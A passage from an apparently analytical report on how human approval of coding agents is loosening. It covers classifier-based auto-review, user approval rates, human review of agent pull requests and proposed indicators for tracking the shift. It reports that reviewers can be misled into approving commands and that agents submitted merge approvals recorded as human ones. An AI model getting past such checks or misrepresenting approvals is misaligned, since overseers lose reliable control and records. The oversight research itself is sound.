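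Cursor made a similar feature the default for new users. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. These rates can't show which company's reviewer is stricter, because each reviewer checks a different selection of actions.

Anthropic went furthest in August, when it made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that manual approval had become a habit, since users approved 97% of requests. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless, and even OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of requests.

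Anthropic found stronger evidence in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It had them work with a coding agent and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The gap between the testers and the classifier is very large, although the testers may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose.

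Automatic review can loosen or tighten control, depending on what it replaces. Anthropic says it is no substitute for careful human review of important systems. But 25% of Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, perfect human reviewers would stop at most 75% of them. A classifier that ran in every session and missed 17% would stop 83%. The classifier won't run in every session, though, because the new default doesn't override a setting the user has already chosen.

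A classifier also limits an agent less reliably than a sandbox or a fixed rule. Trębacz and colleagues found that their automated reviewer could be misled into approving commands, and warned against relying on it to guarantee security. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* calls its classifier "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". A company that replaces human approval with a classifier therefore still needs hard limits on what the agent can reach.

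### What people still check

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, independently surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. The researchers recruited participants through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, so the sample doesn't represent all developers, and about a third were freelance or independent.

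People who carefully reviewed an agent's code weren't much more careful about its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a problem because a command can delete data or send a password elsewhere without leaving a trace in the finished code.

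Wu and colleagues also found no sign that people who gave agents more freedom compensated with other safeguards. They tested 110 pairings of autonomy in one activity with use of one safeguard, and none showed a significant link. People who knew of a security incident or worrying practice were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). This association held after adjusting for how much they used agents.

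Many developers do set limits before the agent starts. In the same survey, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions and 53% restricted the agent's access. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly found that, when granting permissions, software practitioners gave agents more freedom inside a defined workspace and paid closer attention to risky or unexpected requests.

People can also check an agent's work before it becomes part of the main program. On GitHub, a proposed change is called a pull request, and other people or software can review it before someone merges it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agents' pull requests received a recorded review, but agents alone did 58% of those reviews. A person took part in the other 42%, or about 30% of all the agents' pull requests. Agents alone also did 53% of the reviews of code that people had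 submitted.

The evidence on whether human review is becoming rarer is mixed. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index of public code on GitHub, found a human reviewer on 45.5% of merged agent pull requests in established projects between mid-July and mid-August 2026, down from 55.7% in May and early June. The fall is a little too large to put down to chance, with samples of 268 and 230, but the later figure includes an additional agent, ZCode, whose work had a human reviewer only 13% of the time. For Claude Code alone, the share rose from 33% to 44%, though that change could be due to chance. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from programmers' written opinions rather than measurements, gives a reason to expect less careful review. Many of the programmers say that agents produce code faster than people can review it, so reviewers skim changes or approve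 them without proper scrutiny.

A recorded approval may not show that anyone read the code change. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined a financial technology startup where agents worked through employees' accounts. In 71 merges into the main program, an agent had submitted the approval that the company's rules required, and GitHub recorded it as a person's. The employee may have made the decision and told the agent to submit it, but nobody had recorded whether this happened. Surveys and counts of pull requests could both wrongly include such approvals as human review.

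### Limits set by the company

While individual programmers approve fewer actions, their employers are gaining control over the settings. In spring 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced Autopilot, a mode in which Copilot's agents approve their own actions. By June, company administrators could stop employees from skipping permission requests, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026). Claude Code administrators can similarly choose a default for everyone or turn automatic review off.

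Some companies have used these controls to allow more autonomy. Anthropic reports that Garner Health made automatic review the default for all 550 of its employees, and that the payroll company Gusto adopted it because constant approval requests were leading engineers to switch off the checks altogether. Anthropic sells the product and chose both examples as success stories. Large companies as a whole have adopted automatic review more slowly than individuals, partly because Anthropic left it optional on its enterprise plan to give administrators time to consider it.

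*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long task. It recommends that they make decisions at fixed points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, and that companies relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. When automatic review is the default, new users give the agent more freedom before they have seen how it performs on their own work, which reverses part of the recommended order.

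Human approval of coding agents' individual steps is loosening, and classifiers and company-wide settings are taking over some of the checking. There is less evidence of this shift for other kinds of agents. Human review remained the final check at the companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied. In a survey by Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, people verified 69% of agents' decisions in large companies, and about half of agent projects were still trials, according to *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026).

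Good records matter more when nobody approves each step, because they may be the only way to find out what an agent did. Yet only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Some harnesses save a transcript automatically, but a person or another program still has to read it to find mistakes.

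## What measurements would show the shift advancing or reversing?

Most of the evidence on models, harnesses and restrictions comes from a single date, or from two dates with different samples. To detect a shift, researchers would have to repeat the same measurements for several years. The table lists six candidate measurements. The shift is advancing if systems contribute more of the capability or restrict agents more, and reversing if the opposite happens. The thresholds are judgements about how large a change must be before it is hard to explain by chance or a change in the sample.

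| Indicator | Latest reading | Advance | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of score variation due to the harness and its interaction with the model | About 25% in one medical study, under 2% to 97% elsewhere | Up 10 points over two model generations | Down 10 points |
| Months until a new model does as well without a harness component | No regular data | Median above 18 | Median below 6 |
| Share of the best available performance that ordinary customers can't buy | About 8% on one set of command-line tasks | Above 15% on general work at two labs | Below 3% |
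| Monitoring compute and fallback rate | 20% extra on monitored work at OpenAI; fallbacks in under 5% of early Fable 5 sessions | Either doubles, with no rise in false alarms | Either halves, and the checks catch less |
| Tool calls between human decisions | Fewer than 10 steps for 68% of deployed agents in a 2025 survey | Median halves | Median doubles, and no automatic check replaces the person |
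| Share of compute that runs agents without training a model | Unknown | Up 10 points over two years | Down 10 points |

### Shares of the variation in scores

In a crossed experiment, researchers run every model in every harness on the same tasks, several times each. They can then write each score as

score = mean + model + harness + model-by-harness + task + rerun noise.

The mean is the average of all the scores. The model term is how far one model's average is above or below that mean, and the harness term is the same difference for a harness. The model-by-harness term, or interaction, is how far a pairing scores above or below what the averages predict. The task term reflects how hard a task is for every agent. Rerun noise is the variation in score when the same agent repeats the same task. A fuller formula also has terms for tasks that suit one model or one harness.

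Each term's share of the variation is the sum of its squares over all runs, divided by the total for all terms. Suppose an older model scores 40 in a plain harness and 50 in a full one, while a newer model scores 60 and 62. Ignoring noise, the model accounts for 83% of the variation, the harness for 12% and the interaction for 5%.

Those percentages don't show whether a harness helps newer models more or less than older ones. They would be the same if the older model had gained 2 points from the full harness and the newer one 10, with every average unchanged. Researchers should therefore also report G(t), the gain over a minimal harness in each generation.

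*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, with three runs of each combination. After averaging over tasks, it found that the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

The same calculation gives very different results for other published scores. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the harness accounts for 88% of the variation and the model for 3%. In the InfoOrgBench results from Ou and colleagues, the model accounts for 98.5% and the harness for 0.4%. Interaction and noise make up the rest in each case. Zhang and colleagues compared closely matched models, unlike Ou and colleagues. To track a trend, researchers would need a fixed rule for choosing models and harnesses, such as the newest model from each of the five largest developers and the five most widely used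 harnesses.

### Why a ratio of ranges is unsafe

Dividing the range of scores across harnesses by the range across models is simpler than the full calculation, but the resulting ratio differs greatly across three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Harness range | Model range | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified leaderboard | 19.4 | 22.8 | 0.85 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 4.9 | 16.8 | 0.29 |
| InfoOrgBench | 1.3 | 27.2 | 0.05 |

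The harness ranges were calculated differently. Hu and colleagues took the leaderboard figure from the best and worst harnesses for a single model, whereas the InfoOrgBench figure uses each harness's average over nine models. For Claude Haiku 4.5 alone, the range on InfoOrgBench is 5.3 points, which raises the ratio to 0.19. The choice of model matters on Agents' Last Exam too. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) found the 4.9-point range with GPT-5.5, but the range with Claude Opus 4.7 was 7.2 points, which gives a ratio of 0.43.

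Ranges also tend to grow with the number of items compared. Agents' Last Exam compared 5 harnesses and 12 models. If harnesses and models varied equally, with normally distributed scores, the harness range would typically be only about 0.7 times the model range. One very weak model or harness can also determine the whole range.

Comparing variances avoids the problem of unequal numbers, but their ratio can still mislead. Zhang and colleagues report that harness variance was 7.8 times model variance. Wang and colleagues show algebraically that this kind of ratio includes the interaction between model and harness in both variances. Leaving the interaction out of both raises the ratio to about 30. Reporting it as a separate share of the variance avoids having to choose whether to include it.

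A precise estimate of the harness share requires more harnesses than most studies use. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial with simulated data, estimates the variance between three models at 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A study with three harnesses would give a similarly imprecise estimate, however many tasks it included.

More tasks also do little to settle which model is best if each model suits different harnesses. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measure how well a ranking of models would hold up in other harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with unlimited tasks from one benchmark, this reliability can't exceed

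V_model / (V_model + V_interaction / *n*),

where V is variance and *n* is the number of harnesses. If the interaction has half the variance of the model term, the limit is 0.67 with one harness and 0.86 with three. For the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analysed, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10.

### When a harness component stops helping

A component's useful life begins when it improves the best available model and ends when a newer model does as well without it. "As well" needs a strict test, such as requiring the 90% interval for the difference to lie within 2 points of zero. A statistically insignificant difference isn't enough, because many useful components would show no significant benefit in a test with 45 tasks.

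Nobody seems to collect these dates regularly. *DarwinX* (2026), which describes an automatic search for better harnesses, says it did not measure how much of a harness survives a change of model. One end date comes from Claude Fable 5, which finished *Pokémon FireRed* without the navigation tools earlier models had relied on, but a single game is a very small sample.

Companies' maintenance records could help measure the shift. *Build or Adopt?* (2026), a case study of software testing at Volvo, reports that a team with its own harness must revise the harness's components for every new model generation it adopts. With a general-purpose harness, the vendor does most of that work. But a component may stay in the code long after it stops helping, so researchers would still have to test the agent with and without it.

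Testing a component by itself can also make it look useless when it helps in combination with another. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), adding only a ledger to a 9-billion-parameter model made no detectable difference, but adding both the ledger and a file of lessons raised the model's score by 0.092 on tasks held out from development.

Components that still help have no end date, and leaving them out makes useful lives look too short. If two of five components lasted 6 and 10 months and the other three still help after 12, the two finished ones average 8 months, but the median for all five is more than 12.

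### What ordinary customers can't buy

Let F be the best score that any outside customer can get on a fixed set of tasks, including customers in restricted programmes. Let U be the best score that an ordinary customer can get. The restricted share is then

1 − U/F.

Claude Fable 5.1 scores 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9%, which gives a share of about 8%. Calculating U with the lab's own products and again with API access alone would show how much the lab sells only through its products.

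The choice of tasks could easily distort this measure. A set of hacking tasks would exaggerate how restricted most customers are, and tasks that every model can solve would hide the restriction. The share can also fall because an open-weight model catches up, even if no lab has relaxed a restriction. Models that a lab keeps to itself don't count towards F, so the measure wouldn't capture a lab's decision to stop selling its strongest models.

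Outsiders can't calculate the share for GPT-6 Astra's skill at exploiting software, because OpenAI's charts lack matching scores for ordinary customers.

### Checks by software and by people

A fall in OpenAI's 20% figure wouldn't necessarily mean weaker control, because better classifiers could lower it while catching more harmful actions. To interpret the figure, outsiders would need to know how many deliberately planted harmful actions the monitoring catches and how often it stops harmless work. A fall in fallback rates also wouldn't necessarily mean weaker control. Labs should report these rates per task instead of per session.

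Variance in safety scores should be analyzed separately. In an analysis by Gringras, the interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the random variation in these scores. A model that does well on one safety test may therefore do much worse on another, so a trend on a single test would be weak evidence about safety in general.

Steps are a poor unit for measuring how often humans check an agent's work, because a step means different things in different harnesses. When Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3.7-Max on bug fixes, it averaged 72 tool calls in 37 steps with OpenCode, but 42 tool calls in 44 steps with mini-SWE-agent. Counting tool calls between human decisions is fairer, though one shell command can still do a great deal.

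The count should separate agents that can only read data from those that can change it. It should also record whether a person, a fixed rule or a classifier could have stopped each action. Otherwise, a company that replaced manual approval with automatic review would appear to have removed its controls.

### Compute for training and for running agents

One indicator would be the compute used to run agents outside training, both on labs' internal work and for customers. The usual split between R&D and inference doesn't isolate this compute, because labs run agents for both. A useful report would separately list compute for updating weights, generating attempts at tasks for training, running agents on internal work, serving customers' agents, and serving chat.

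Even this split would be only indirect evidence of where a lab puts its effort, because the share would also rise if the lab sold more agent usage. Comparing the share with the number of customers and the compute used per completed task would help separate sales growth from a change in how the agents work.

### The missing experiment

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes the "single most consequential open measurement problem" it found as how to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. The most direct way to measure how the two contributions change is to test each successive model with each successive version of a harness.

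Researchers have already done parts of this. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested many releases of a harness with one model, and Hu and colleagues tested successive models in harnesses from a single date. Liu and Han tested Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code. On their 45 hardest tasks, the old release's result was within one task of those with a current release, but a moderate gain might not show up in so few tasks.

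The full experiment could use four successive models from each of two developers. It would run them in one minimal harness that never changes and in four dated releases of each of two commercial harnesses, one for each model generation. With 300 tasks and three runs of every combination, that makes

8 models × 9 harnesses × 300 tasks × 3 runs = 64,800 attempts.

Each attempt with Claude Opus 5.5 on Liu and Han's hardest tasks cost about $0.40, and each attempt by a frontier agent on Agents' Last Exam cost $3 to $10. The experiment would therefore cost roughly $26,000 to $650,000, a lot for a university group but very little for a frontier lab.

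Testing each year's model in both years' harnesses would show how much of the improvement came from the harness. Suppose last year's model scores 50 in last year's harness and 54 in this year's, while this year's model scores 62 and 70. The new harness adds 4 points to the old model's score and 8 to the new one's. On average, the harness accounts for 6 points of the 20-point gain, and the model for the other 14. If the harness accounted for more than half of the gain in two successive generations, that would be good evidence that capability was shifting towards systems, although the threshold of half is a judgement.

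Three runs should be enough for most comparisons. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a standard formula for the reliability of an average over *k* runs,

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the reliability of one run. If *r* is 0.6, three runs raise it to 0.82.

The tasks should be private, because newer models that had trained on them would seem to need less help from a harness than they really do. The tasks should also include long projects as well as bug fixes. Agents' Last Exam is a good candidate because about 90% of its 1,490 tasks are private.

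Old software may be harder to test. Ben Sghaier and colleagues excluded the earliest releases of Qwen Code because those releases lacked the necessary logs or couldn't connect to a local model. Developers also retire closed models, so researchers would have to test each generation while it was still available. Including some open-weight models would let others repeat part of the experiment later.

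### Who already has the data

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is the closest existing source for the variance shares. Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 attempts from it, made by 54 models in 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks. However, each benchmark has only two or three harnesses, and repeated attempts with the same combination are rare. Rankings of complete agents are very reliable (at least 0.935), but the reliability for the models inside them ranges from 0.15 to 0.84.

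Leaderboards should also record the exact version of each harness. Codex had 518 releases in 293 days, so its name alone doesn't identify what a benchmark tested. Floridi and colleagues argue for treating the harness as a versioned part of the system and recording both the changes it may make to itself and those it actually makes. Zhang and colleagues propose a "harness card" that would list a harness's tools, context rules, checks and permissions. They say a useful comparison needs at least two models and two harnesses, with every model run in every harness.

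The labs hold most of the data for the other indicators. They have not regularly published what share of their work they monitor, which harmful actions their checks miss, or how much compute goes to agents rather than other uses. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions and OpenAI's estimate of monitoring costs are useful, but each would have to be repeated with the same definitions to show a trend. The gap in benchmark results is probably the easiest to close, since a lab could publish scores for the version ordinary customers get alongside those for the restricted tier.
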